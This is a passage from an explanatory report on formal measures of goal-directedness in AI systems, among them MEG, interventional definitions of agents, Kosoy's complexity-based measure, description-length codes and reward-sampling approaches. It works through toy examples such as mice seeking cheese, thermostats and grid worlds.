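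An observer can't compute MEG from recorded behaviour alone. The slope for β has two terms, the system's own expected utility and that of the soft-optimal policy. The observer can estimate the first from the record, but must be able to run the soft-optimal policy in the environment to estimate the second. For example, a content recommender's logs contain its offers and its users' reactions, but not how the same users would have reacted to a soft-optimal recommender's offers. The observer doesn't need an explicit causal model if they can run different policies and measure the variables that the candidate utility functions depend on.

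The other obstacle is the size of the problem. Each step of gradient ascent requires a new plan covering every state, action and time step, and a neural-network utility function may need many steps. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, and a hundred yes-or-no variables already have about 10^30 combinations. For a language model, the state before each token is all the text so far, and there are about 10^4,699 possible texts of 1,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000. Soft value iteration can't visit them all, so an observer would have to approximate Q by sampling or with another neural network. MacDermott and colleagues suggest such methods but did not try them.

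The formula for goals that are reached or missed avoids planning, but it requires the success rate of a random policy. If that rate is one in a billion, it would take billions of runs of the random policy to see even a few successes. The difficulty is worse with several agents because, as Rajcic and Søgaard point out, when two agents' decisions depend on each other, the usual method of solving for both scales exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

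### Language models since then

No one appears to have published a calculation of MEG for a trained neural network or a language-model agent in 2025 or 2026. Recent work on language models uses other measures.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, a later paper led by MEG co-author Tom Everitt, compares a model's performance with what its abilities would allow. In one task, a model can take noisy measurements of some blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. With three blocks between 5 and 10 cm high, a random pair averages 15 cm and the two tallest average 16.25 cm. To estimate what a model could achieve, the researchers tested how accurately it measured a single block as a separate task, then simulated choosing the tallest pair with errors of that size. If the simulated towers averaged 16.1 cm and the model's real ones 15.8 cm, their gains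 over a random pair would be 1.1 cm and 0.8 cm, and the model's score would be 0.8/1.1 = 0.73.

This requires only simulations, not soft-optimal planning, but someone has to break the task into parts and test each one. The researchers queried the eight models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task.

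The same paper criticises earlier work, including MEG, for equating goal-directedness with task performance and ignoring differences in ability. This criticism is fair to known-utility MEG in an MDP, which depends on the policy only through its expected utility, but less fair to the unknown-utility version. On CliffWorld, the policy with ε = 0.1 scored 2.4 for the environment's reward and 26.1 for the best reward that the network could find, so the second score must reflect more than performance on the task.

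In February 2026 Arghal and colleagues studied a language-model agent on grids, and reported its success rates and per-action accuracy but not MEG. Their main grids had at most 225 squares and deterministic moves, so MEG would have been easy to compute. On one set of grids the agent reached the goal in 75.5% of runs. If a random agent reached it in 1% of runs, the known-utility score for reaching the goal would be 2.9 nats.

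Nobody seems to have applied MEG to a network's hidden states either. Research on the internals of language models has instead looked for goals directly. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen-2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter coding model, on prompts that list several small programming tasks. They found 122 attention heads (the parts of a network that move information between tokens) whose output encodes the task the model is about to carry out. A description generated from that output three tokens before the model started its next step matched that step at least 90% of the time. When they copied the output into a program in another language, the model often carried out the same task there in different code. The experiment identifies which of the tasks listed in the prompt comes next, but does not measure how strongly the model pursues it.

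## Changed conditions, other agents and whether the score is objective

The scores for the mice and the CliffWorld agents reflect only the situations they reached. MEG averages over the moves a policy makes, so how a system would act in places it never visits doesn't affect its score. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can therefore get arbitrarily different scores if they act differently at the start and then spend their time in different places.

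Suppose two mice each start at a fork. Each path leads to a room where a mouse makes twenty choices between two boxes, one of which contains cheese. Both mice would always open the box with the cheese in the east room and open boxes at random in the west room, but one goes east at the fork and the other goes west. The east-going mouse gets all twenty pieces and scores 20 × ln 2 = 13.86 nats toward cheese. The west-going mouse gets ten on average, as a random mouse would, and scores 0. With more choices in each room, the gap could be arbitrarily large. A mouse with the same habits that tossed a coin at the fork would average fifteen pieces and score 2.62 nats.

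The score of 0 fairly describes what the west-going mouse did, but it is a poor guide to what the mouse would do if someone blocked the west path.

### Goals that agree until conditions change

MEG can also give a high score to the wrong goal. Suppose a lamp lights up on the left or the right at random, and the cheese is always under it. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.693 for wanting cheese and 0.693 for wanting to be under the lamp. MacDermott and colleagues call a goal like being under the lamp *spurious*. It predicts behaviour well under particular conditions, perhaps because it correlates with the true goal, and stops doing so when the conditions change. They suggest scoring the system under interventions as well, since the true goal should keep predicting. Here is the cheese-seeking mouse after an experimenter moves the lamp:

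| Where the lamp is | Toward the cheese | Toward the lamp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always with the cheese | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| On a random side | 0.693 | 0 |
| Always on the other side from the cheese | 0.693 | 0.693 |

In the last row, the mouse never goes to the lamp under the new conditions. The unsigned measure counts reliable avoidance as goal-directedness, so an observer who scored the old and new conditions separately would get 0.693 for the lamp both times. The observer has to use one utility function and one β for all the conditions together to expose the spurious goal. Across all the conditions, the mouse reaches the lamp half the time, so the score falls to 0.

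MacDermott and colleagues leave this extension to future work, and no one appears to have published a version of MEG that does it. Anyone who tries will have to decide which interventions to include. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), which is about planning rather than measuring goals, treats a change of conditions as an intervention on a causal model. It proves that a suitable intervention can turn any starting distribution of a variable into any other. But comparing the distributions before and after doesn't always identify the intervention. For example, moving the cheese to the opposite side on every trial and placing it at random both put it on the left in half the trials. An observer who recorded only how often the cheese was on each side couldn't tell these interventions apart, although the first always separates the cheese from the lamp and the second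 does so only half the time.

### Agents as systems that adapt

The suggestion comes from an earlier approach that uses interventions from the start. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three icy squares. It goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, and going left gets it 30% of the time. If an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, going left becomes the better choice. A mouse that learns of the change and switches to going left counts as an agent.

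A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. MEG cannot take this into account. If rocks come in a hundred sizes, only one of which blocks the pipe, and the observer treats the rock's size as its decision, the rock scores ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats for the goal of stopping the water.

To turn the definition into a procedure, Kenton and colleagues pair every variable with a *mechanism variable*, which sets how that variable depends on its parents. In the example, the mechanism variables are the chance of slipping, the chance that the cheese is on the right, and the mouse's decision rule. The experimenter changes one mechanism while holding the others fixed, and checks whether the mouse's rule changes. The new conditions must last for many trials so that the mouse can learn about them.

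Further tests distinguish the mouse's goals from its means. If the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese. The mouse should also stop responding to changes in the cheese once its choice no longer affects where it ends up. If it kept responding, it would not be doing so for the sake of the result. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the right decisions and utilities, but the proof assumes that agents choose optimally after every change and never switch between equally good policies for no reason. The 80/20 mouse violates the first assumption. Without these assumptions, the procedure can label something as a decision when it isn't one.

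It can also reveal influence that an ordinary diagram does not show. Some researchers had proposed that a content recommender should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers often fit such models to past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommended content, the fitted model would change, and so would the recommender's policy. By their definition, the recommender therefore influences its users in a goal-directed way.

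Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on where the observer draws its boundary. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent by itself. But the thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the training of a reinforcement-learning system as an agent but, in general, not the resulting policy, because it no longer changes. MEG, however, can give such a policy a high score.

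An interventional version of MEG would put the thermostat somewhere in between. Suppose it has two possible responses, the cooler reverses which one is right, and the cooler is in place on one trial in ten. The thermostat is then right 90% of the time. If the observer's model gives the thermostat information about which device is connected, it scores 0.368 nats, because a system with that information could always be right. If the model doesn't, it scores the full 0.693 nats, because its fixed rule is the best policy available. With the cooler in place half the time, it scores 0 either way. So the score would depend on the mix of interventions and on what information the observer assumes the system can have.

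Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses the same thermostat to introduce a theorem by Richens and Everitt about systems that do adapt. If a system knows which intervention is in force and does nearly as well as possible under all of them, its choices reveal a causal model of its environment. Suppose one treatment works only when a hidden factor is present and another works only when it is absent. The experimenter sets the probability of the factor and tells the system what it is. If the system switches to the first treatment once the probability passes 0.4, it must be acting as if that treatment, when it works, is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as effective as the second is when it works. Repeating this procedure recovers the rest of the model. The method requires the system's utility function as an input, and it applies only when the decision doesn't change the variables that the utility depends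 on.

### What MEG gains and gives up

MacDermott and Everitt worked on both papers, and MacDermott and colleagues list several problems with the earlier procedure. The main problem is that nothing defines which variables are mechanisms. The cheese example from the start of this report has the same causal structure as the icy mouse, and an observer can draw it with or without mechanism variables. The procedure finds an agent in one drawing and none in the other, although both describe the same mouse. MEG uses an ordinary causal network and gives the same score for both.

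Kenton and colleagues have a partial defence. In repeated trials, an experimenter can distinguish a change to a mechanism, which lasts long enough for the mouse to adapt, from a change to a variable on a single trial. That makes the labels less arbitrary for a laboratory mouse, but it doesn't help with a system that nobody can test repeatedly.

The procedure also requires the system's utility to be among the variables in the model, while MEG adds utility as a hypothesis about the system. The procedure gives only a yes-or-no answer, and it is hard to run on a real system because it needs experiments on every mechanism. Tom Everitt wrote in a comment on a forum post by zac_kenton that the main value of the work was to clarify concepts, and that whether practical algorithms exist was "almost irrelevant".

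MacDermott and colleagues concede that MEG's main drawback is that its scores may not hold outside the conditions in which the observer measured them. For example, only a test in a wider pipe would distinguish the rock from a system that wants to stop the water.

### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard argue against the formula with some odd cases. In the first, the mouse is in a grid with no cheese, so every strategy is equally good and wandering at random is indistinguishable from seeking cheese. They conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed toward anything it can't influence. In another, a stone that can't move replaces the mouse. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

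MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is 0 if nothing the decision influences feeds into the utility. As stated, this doesn't cover the black hole, because the mouse's move does influence its route into the hole. But the proof needs only that every policy has the same expected utility, and that is true here too. The answers still depend on how the observer models each case:

| Case | The observer's model | MEG (nats) |
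| --- | --- | --- |
| No cheese | The mouse wants cheese | 0 |
| Stone | It has no moves, or its moves do nothing; it wants cheese | 0 |
| Stone | It could go left, go right or stay, and always stays; it wants cheese | 0.405 |
| Black hole | The mouse wants to be in the hole | 0 |
| Black hole | The mouse always enters from the left, and wants to | 0.693 |

The formula needs no modification to handle the cheeseless grid, where it gives every behaviour a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed toward the cheese. That is true, but 0 is also the score a random mouse gets when there is cheese. The objection would matter if the score were a fraction of the best possible score, because that fraction would be 0/0. The 2025 measure for language models, which Rajcic and Søgaard think could deal with the stone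 and the black hole, is such a fraction, and for a stone its numerator and denominator are both 0.

If the observer models the stone as able to move, the stone gets a positive score for reliably failing to reach the cheese. The signed variant changes this score to −0.405, but the stone would still score ln 3 = 1.099 for the goal of staying where it is. This is the same mistake as in Dennett's lectern example, and the formula doesn't prevent it. An observer has to check that the options are real, for instance by pushing the stone and seeing whether it ever moves by itself.

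In the black hole example, the score depends on the choice of target. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that whether the mouse is goal-directed depends on the observer's ontology. But one row in the table is about whether the mouse is trying to end up in the hole, and the other is about whether it prefers to enter from the left. The mouse's behaviour can provide evidence only about the second. The same limit applies to the grid without cheese, where a mouse desperate for cheese and one that doesn't care both score 0.

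### Two mice that react to each other

The zero-influence property doesn't resolve Rajcic and Søgaard's last case, because the decisions in it affect the outcome. Two mice are in a grid with cheese at one end. Each can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision, and they move at the same time. The arrows between their decisions form a loop, and a causal Bayesian network can't contain loops, so MEG isn't defined. Letting one mouse go first removes the loop, but if that mouse moves away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

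An observer can still score one mouse by treating the other as part of its environment. Suppose there is cheese on both sides, but if both mice pick the same side, they fight and get nothing. One mouse, Ada, always goes left. If the other, Ben, always goes right, going left is Ada's only optimal policy, and she scores 0.693 toward cheese. If Ben tosses a coin to pick a side, all her policies do equally well and she scores 0, although she behaves as before.

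That is no worse than the score changing when an experimenter moves the lamp. But there is a problem if Ben learns. MEG scores Ada by comparing her with other mice she might have been, including one that picks sides at random, and calculating how well they would do against Ben as he is now. Ben might have learned a different policy against a random mouse. An observer can hold his policy fixed, which ignores his adaptation, or model both mice as players in a game, which requires assumptions about how they reason about each other. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the formula doesn't settle this choice, and that game-theoretic models quickly become impractical to compute. Their objection is strongest against using MEG on systems that spend their time dealing with people or other AI systems.

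### Whether the score is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard's general argument starts from Dennett's account of goals, which MacDermott and colleagues also adopt. On this account, several interpretations of one system can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. A measure that relies on the account therefore can't be said to track a single goal that the system really has. For this reason, Rajcic and Søgaard think a score shows only how well a model fits the system, and they add that anyone who looks for intentional behaviour will find it.

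They accept these scores as one tool among others, so long as researchers state their assumptions prominently and use the scores only where those assumptions are suitable. They would prefer to run realistic simulations with many agents and study features such as persistence without assuming any goals. But they admit that simulations that match how people use AI agents now may not match how people use them later, so this alternative is also vulnerable to changed conditions.

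The table above supports the premise that scores depend on the observer's choices, but scores can still carry information about the system. Two observers who agree on the options, the candidate goals and the baseline will calculate the same score, and only the mouse's behaviour can change it. If a mouse's score toward cheese rises from 0.193 to 0.368 while those choices stay fixed, the mouse has become more reliable at getting cheese. Disagreement about the candidate goals has a limited effect, because adding candidates can raise the maximum score but never lower it. Disagreement about the options is more serious. A critic who thinks the rock could only have been one size will give it a score of 0 instead of 4.6.

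### One system, many interpretations

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) give the pluralism a mathematical form in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. They describe a system only by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and pair it with an imagined environment that contains a success condition. A policy is optimal if it makes success at some point as likely as possible. They prove that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is the unique optimal policy for some such environment, and in general there are many such environments for the same policy.

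For a run of fixed length, half of this is easy to see. The observer can imagine an environment that can produce any sequence of inputs and grants success at the end only if every output was the one this system would give. Only the system's own policy succeeds there every time. This works for a chess computer, a lectern or the watchman who always goes clockwise round his eight rooms. The watchman scored 0 for every utility function that added up values for rooms because the building and his options were fixed, whereas McGregor and colleagues also let the observer imagine a different building.

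Random behaviour can be uniquely optimal too, if the observer limits what the system could have done. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle about an absent-minded driver. In a simple version, he has to leave the motorway at the second exit but can't remember whether he has already passed the first. He leaves too early if he always exits, and misses both exits if he never does. His best policy is to exit with probability ½ each time, which succeeds ½ × ½ = 25% of the time. MEG gives him a score of 0 because his behaviour is the same as MEG's baseline.

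Even observers who agree about the real environment can disagree about what the system believes. Levine imagines a drone with a faulty map that delivers its pizza into traffic. Someone who saw only the delivery might think the drone was trying to block the road. Levine notes that the same behaviour fits many combinations of world-model and goal, and that without further assumptions no method can recover both from behaviour alone. MEG makes such an assumption by computing its predictions in the real environment. It therefore treats the drone's false belief as a different goal or as incompetence.

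The number of agents can also depend on which variables the model includes. In actor-critic learning, one component, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward each action will bring. When Kenton and colleagues include all the variables, they find two agents, an actor whose goal is a high estimate and a critic whose goal is an accurate one. With fewer variables, they find a single agent whose goal is reward, and they consider both descriptions accurate.

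McGregor and colleagues doubt that anyone can, even in principle, tell agents from non-agents by whether their behaviour is optimal for some task. That is a problem for a test that has to sort systems into those two groups, but MEG tests only whether a stated goal predicts a system's behaviour better than chance in a stated environment. An observer can check the environment by experiment.

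## Measures based on how much a goal compresses behaviour

Every deterministic policy is optimal for some goal, but many of those goals take as long to state as the behaviour itself. A goal made up to fit an erratic mouse has to list the mouse's habits, while "it wants the cheese" is short however many moves the mouse makes. Description-length measures therefore rate behaviour as goal-directed if naming a goal, and then listing where the behaviour departs from it, takes fewer bits than describing the behaviour directly.

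The *description length* K(x) of an object x, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that prints x in some fixed programming language. A *two-part code* describes an object with a model plus the details the model leaves out. For an agent's behaviour, the model is a goal plus a *planner*, a program that works out good moves for any goal. The details are the agent's mistakes and its choices between equally good moves.

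### A mouse on 25 squares

Suppose a mouse lives on a 5 by 5 grid with cheese in one corner, and makes the same move each time it is on a given square. A direct description of its behaviour is a table that lists one of four moves for each of the 24 squares without cheese. Each move takes 2 bits, so the table takes 48 bits.

To describe the same mouse by its goal, the observer first specifies which of the 25 squares the mouse wants to reach, which takes log₂ 25 = 4.6 bits. On the eight squares in the same row or column as the cheese, only one move shortens the path, so the goal determines what the mouse does. Each of the other 16 squares has two equally good moves, and specifying which one the mouse makes takes 1 bit per square. The total is 20.6 bits, which is 27.4 bits shorter than the description without the goal, not counting the bits needed to describe the planner.

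If the planner takes 200 bits to describe, that is more than the goal saves on this grid. But the observer has to describe the planner only once. With eight such grids and the cheese in a different place on each, the savings add up to 219 bits, which is more than the planner takes. A single 20 by 20 grid would also be enough, because the saving there is 428 bits.

A mouse that makes mistakes needs a longer description. The observer can say how many squares have a wrong move (another 4.6 bits), then which squares they are, then what the mouse does there:

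| Squares with a wrong move | Bits using the goal | Saving on the 48-bit table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25.3 | 22.7 |
| 3 | 37.9 | 10.1 |
| 6 | 45.5 | 2.5 |
| 14 | 55.7 | −7.7 |

The first row saves less than 27.4 bits because this code also has to record that there are no mistakes. The last row is a typical random table, which has 14 wrong moves on average, and describing it by a goal takes more bits than copying it out. Another goal might fit the random table better by luck, but the 4.6 bits used to name the goal account for that search. Doubling the number of candidate goals adds one bit to the description, whereas MEG has no such correction.

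No other code would do much better on random tables. *Goals and short descriptions* points out that most lookup tables are incompressible because there are too few short descriptions for them all. If no description is the beginning of another, at most one table in 2^k can have a description at least k bits shorter than 48 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand can save ten bits.

The 27.4 bits can also be derived from a probability. A random table makes a path-shortening move on every square with probability (1/2)^16 × (1/4)^8 = 2^(−32). The perfect mouse therefore has 32 bits of optimisation power, and subtracting the 4.6 bits for the goal leaves 27.4.

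### Short rules without goals

The 48-bit table is a weak baseline, though. If the cheese is in the top left corner, the rule "go left, and at the left wall go up" completely describes one of the perfect mice without referring to a goal. A fair test would compare the length of the goal-based description with K(π), the length of the shortest description of the policy. But the goal, the planner and the list of details together describe the policy, so K(π) can't exceed their total length by more than a few bits, and no goal could pass this test.

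A short description doesn't show that there is a goal either. A mouse that always goes left has a very short description, and so does a clock. *Sophistication*, a quantity from algorithmic statistics, separates the structure in a description from the noise. An object's sophistication is the length of the shortest program that can produce it from some input, where the program and input together must be nearly as short as possible. A random table has almost no sophistication, because the best program just copies its input. In a long record of a maze-solving mouse, the planner would probably be part of the program and the slips part of the input. But a complicated clock would have a long program too, so high sophistication doesn't show that there is a goal.

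### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a research programme for a mathematical theory of agents, compares the goal with something else. Her measure asks how complicated a policy has to be to do as well as this one:

g(π) = the largest value, over all U and M, of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

The minimum is over all policies π′ whose expected utility is at least as high as that of π. U is a utility function and M is a programming language that represents the system's beliefs. The system assigns higher probability to environments with shorter descriptions in M (a Solomonoff prior), and expected utilities are based on those beliefs. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest description of the goal and the beliefs together.

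The term min K(π′) keeps the score low for goals that are easy to achieve. MEG gives a mouse that always goes left the maximum score for the goal of being on the left. Kosoy's score for that goal is near zero, because the simplest policy that gets a mouse to the left has about as short a description as the goal.

Subtracting K(U, M) prevents a system from scoring high on a goal made up to fit its behaviour. The music box with its fixed tune scored 208 nats, or 300 bits, on MEG. If the notes follow no pattern, stating the goal of playing that tune takes about 300 bits, and so does a program that plays it, so the difference is again about zero. Because K(U, M) also counts the beliefs, an observer can't raise the score by explaining an erratic habit as the result of a belief that doing anything else would lead to disaster. That belief would have to contain a description of the habit.

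Kosoy also gives a version based on probability:

g′(π) = the largest value, over all U and M, of [ −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well as π) − K(U, M) ]

This is the policy's optimisation power minus the number of bits needed to state its goal and beliefs. If the random policies were uniformly random tables and the observer treated the grid as known, the perfect mouse would score 32 − 4.6 = 27.4 bits, the same as the saving in the compression example. But Kosoy draws the policies with a probability that roughly halves for each extra bit in their programs. If the program for "go left, then up" takes 12 bits, a random draw produces it with a probability of at least about 1 in 4,096, and the score for reaching the corner falls to at most 12 − 4.6 = 7.4 bits.

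Kosoy shows that g′ can't exceed g by more than a constant. She slightly prefers g, because she doesn't know whether g′ can get close to the length of the policy itself. A third version averages over goals and beliefs instead of picking the best pair. It is an open problem whether all three agree up to a constant.

### The planner's part in the score

In the compression example, a goal has to save enough bits to make up for the planner's length, whereas in Kosoy's measure the planner's length limits the score. A planner together with a goal is itself a policy that does as well as possible on a known grid, so min K(π′) is at most the length of the planner plus the length of the goal. Subtracting the goal's length leaves at most the planner's length. If the planner takes 200 bits, a perfect mouse therefore can't score more than about 200 bits on a grid of any size.

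In chess, for example, exhaustive search is a short program that would play perfectly given enough time, and K ignores running time. So if the observer treats the rules of the game as a known environment, the score for the goal of winning can't exceed the length of that program, even for a grandmaster. A high score requires that no short program turns the goal into good behaviour.

Kosoy's definition allows this because the Solomonoff prior covers every environment that a program can produce, and no program can compute the prior exactly. If no program can match a policy, the policy's score is infinite. Her model case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which maximises expected utility under this prior. Real systems have limited computing power, and she expects to replace both the prior and K with versions that account for this.

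The score also can't be much higher than K(π), so a system with a short program always gets a low score, even if it pursues a goal single-mindedly. The measure is therefore closer to measuring how sophisticated an agent is than how strongly it wants something. A long program doesn't guarantee a high score. Kosoy expects most policies not to be agents, and conjectures that a random process with a short description will on average produce policies with low scores.

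### What the programming language changes

No algorithm can compute K for every object. Proving that a program is the shortest one that prints an object means ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever finish. Any program that prints the object gives an upper bound on K, but a compression score is a difference between two lengths, and upper bounds on both don't bound the difference. For the perfect mouse, finding the rule "go left, then up" lowers the estimated score, while finding a shorter planner raises it.

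The length also depends on the programming language. The shortest descriptions in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most the length of an interpreter between them, which doesn't grow with the object. On one 5 by 5 grid, however, the choice of language determines whether the goal shortens the description. The goal saves about 22 bits in a language with a built-in shortest-path command that takes 5 bits, but adds about 173 bits in a language where the planner takes 200 bits. Over a thousand grids, it saves around 27,000 bits in either language.

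For small systems, then, the score may depend more on the observer's choice of language than on the system's behaviour. Even for large systems, only differences much larger than the constant are meaningful.

Kosoy considers this an improvement on Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's earlier measure of intelligence, which is essentially a policy's expected reward under a Solomonoff prior. Changing the language can change a policy's score on their measure without any useful limit. Kosoy's measure is approximately independent of the language because it searches over M.

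Kosoy also proposes a simpler measure, g₀, which holds the beliefs fixed and searches only over utility functions. An observer could then take the highest-scoring functions as the system's goals. She doubts that this gives a stable answer for a rock, but thinks it might for a system with a very high score. She agreed that her first conjecture to that effect was false as stated after a reader asked whether one could change the utility function far from the optimal policy without affecting what is optimal. For example, one can set the utility to zero after some action that the policy never takes, and the policy remains optimal.

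### Simplicity can't separate goals from mistakes

A separate objection is that even a perfect measure of simplicity might lead to the wrong goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who wants to learn what a person values and knows that people make systematic mistakes. The observer has to infer both a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy.

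Without further assumptions, every reward function is possible, because some planner ignores the reward and produces π anyway. The natural remedy is to prefer the pair with the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that fit perfectly and are obviously wrong as accounts of a person:

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always outputs π, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | The person wants nothing |
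| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise | The person wants to do exactly what they do |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise | The person wants the opposite and always fails |

Each of the three pairs in the table is at most a constant c longer than the shortest compatible pair. Applying p to R in any compatible pair gives π, so a short program can turn the shortest compatible pair into π, and another can turn π into any of the three. Reversing the sign of the reward and building the same reversal into the planner also gives a pair about as short as the original, so a sensible account of a person and an account with exactly opposite values have almost the same length.

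The constant again depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language in which these steps take few bits, but admit that someone could design a language that describes the sensible pair with a single symbol and needs very long descriptions for all others.

Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because the pairs can't be told apart even by an observer who knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. The result that observing two environments can identify a reward doesn't apply here, since it assumes that the observer already knows how the agents plan. An AI that acts on a wrong guess can do badly. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an AI does on the person's behalf, there is a possible reward function under which it falls short of the best by at least half the largest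 possible shortfall.

### Whether the wrong pairs are actually simpler

The theorem shows that the wrong pairs are nearly the shortest. Simplicity misleads an observer only if the wrong pairs are also shorter than the sensible pair, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but don't prove. They argue that a sensible pair must contain a lot of detail about human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers, though irrelevant, changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account has to specify how strong this bias is in each case. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about what counts as a mistake, so the account needs information that isn't in the behaviour. Finally, philosophers and economists have looked for a simple method for a very long time and haven't found one.

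One reply is that a long description can still be the shortest one available. Human behaviour is complicated, so any program that reproduces it will be long. If people act by pursuing goals in a biased way, the sensible pair may be the most compact description of what they do. The pairs in the table would then be slightly longer, since each of them has to contain π. Under a prior that halves for every extra bit, a pair that is ten bits longer is 1,024 times less likely, so the pairs in the table could be much less likely than the sensible pair even if they are only slightly longer.

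Another reply is that the argument proves too much. Physicists split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and one could instead put the whole history into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics. The two cases differ, though, because different laws usually make different predictions about what would have happened if something had been changed. A reward function and its opposite, each with a matching planner, make the same predictions about a person in every possible situation. They differ only in which outcomes they imply would be good for that person.

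The replies weaken the argument that simplicity favours the wrong pairs, but do less to answer the problem of opposite values. Reversing both signs takes a few extra bits in a language with a command for "maximise". In a language with a command only for "minimise", the reversed pair could be shorter, so an observer who used those few bits to choose between the pairs would be relying on an arbitrary choice of language.

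More elaborate rules about simplicity don't solve the problem either. Limiting only the length of the reward function favours the first pair in the table, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the planner favours the other two. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated would exclude all three, but it would allow a combination that uses the first pair in half the situations and the second in the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider adding running time to the length. The planner that always outputs π doesn't use its reward, so it runs about as fast as π itself and its pair remains among the best. The other two pairs also remain among the best if the planner can read the reward function's program and take a shortcut.

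They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people value or what counts as rational that don't come from observation. MEG's assumption that the system is soft-optimal is one example. Looking inside the system might supply others. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. The observer could tell these apart from her algorithm if she would estimate her chances from the cards in the first case and from Bob's behaviour in the second. But the observer would still have to know that a variable that seems to represent the cards really does.

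Kosoy argues that an observer can ascribe a utility function from behaviour alone, and her measure rejects all three pairs. Any policy does as well as any other under a zero reward, so that explanation scores zero. A reward for following π takes about as long to state as π itself, so its score is about zero. Under the reversed reward, the system always takes the worst action, and even very simple policies earn more than it does, so that explanation fails too. The measure can reject these pairs only because it does not leave the choice of planner free. It gives credit for doing well at a goal, and treats any systematic failure as a lack of agency or a sign of some other goal. This is also a normative assumption, and a strong one to make about people.

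### Codes that an observer can compute

Replacing "the shortest program" with a particular code makes the score computable. The grid example did this by listing 25 possible goals and giving each a description of the same length. The same method works for noisy behaviour. Suppose the 80/20 mouse goes towards the cheese in 16 of 20 trials. Recording each move separately takes 20 bits. Using the goal, the observer records how many moves were towards the cheese (log₂ 21 = 4.4 bits) and then which of the 4,845 arrangements occurred (12.2 bits). The total is 16.6 bits, so using the goal saves 3.4 bits. Naming the goal from a list of four would take another 2 bits, reducing the saving to 1.4.

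For the same record, MEG estimates 5.6 bits, because it has no penalty for fitting β. The penalty matters most for random behaviour. If a mouse goes towards the cheese ten times in twenty, describing its behaviour through the goal takes 21.9 bits, 1.9 more than describing it without the goal, while MEG estimates 0. The penalty matters less as the record grows. At 160 out of 200, the code saves 51.8 bits and MEG estimates 55.6. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) penalise mistakes in the same way and use similar simplicity priors to calculate the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device.

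These codes avoid the uncomputable part by fixing the list of goals in advance, so someone has to choose the goals and how long each one's code is. The observer also still needs a planner to work out which moves are good, which is easy on a small grid and hard for a language model. Another substitute is to prefer reward functions that give a reward in only a few states. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) uses such sparse rewards and mentions a simplicity prior like Kosoy's as an alternative.

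## Sampling reward functions and training a classifier

Measures based on description length use the shortest goal that explains a policy, and MEG uses the goal that predicts it best. Xu and Rivera (NeurIPS workshop, 2024) instead consider how many goals would lead to the policy. Every policy is optimal for some reward function, but some policies are optimal for many more than others. Policies that are optimal for many reward functions turn up more often when an observer samples reward functions at random and computes the best policy for each than when the observer picks actions at random.

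### Three ways to draw a policy

The definition covers deterministic MDPs, where an action in a given state always has the same result, and policies that always take the same action in the same state. Xu and Rivera draw policies in three ways:

- *Uniform policy sampling* (UPS) picks a random action for each state.
- *Uniform reward sampling* (URS) gives every transition, or every state, a random reward between −1 and 1, and then picks a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for those rewards.
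- *Uniform sparsity sampling* (USS) does the same, but only some of the transitions or states get a random reward. The others get zero or almost zero.

The goal-directedness of a policy π is the ratio of its probabilities under two of these procedures, for example

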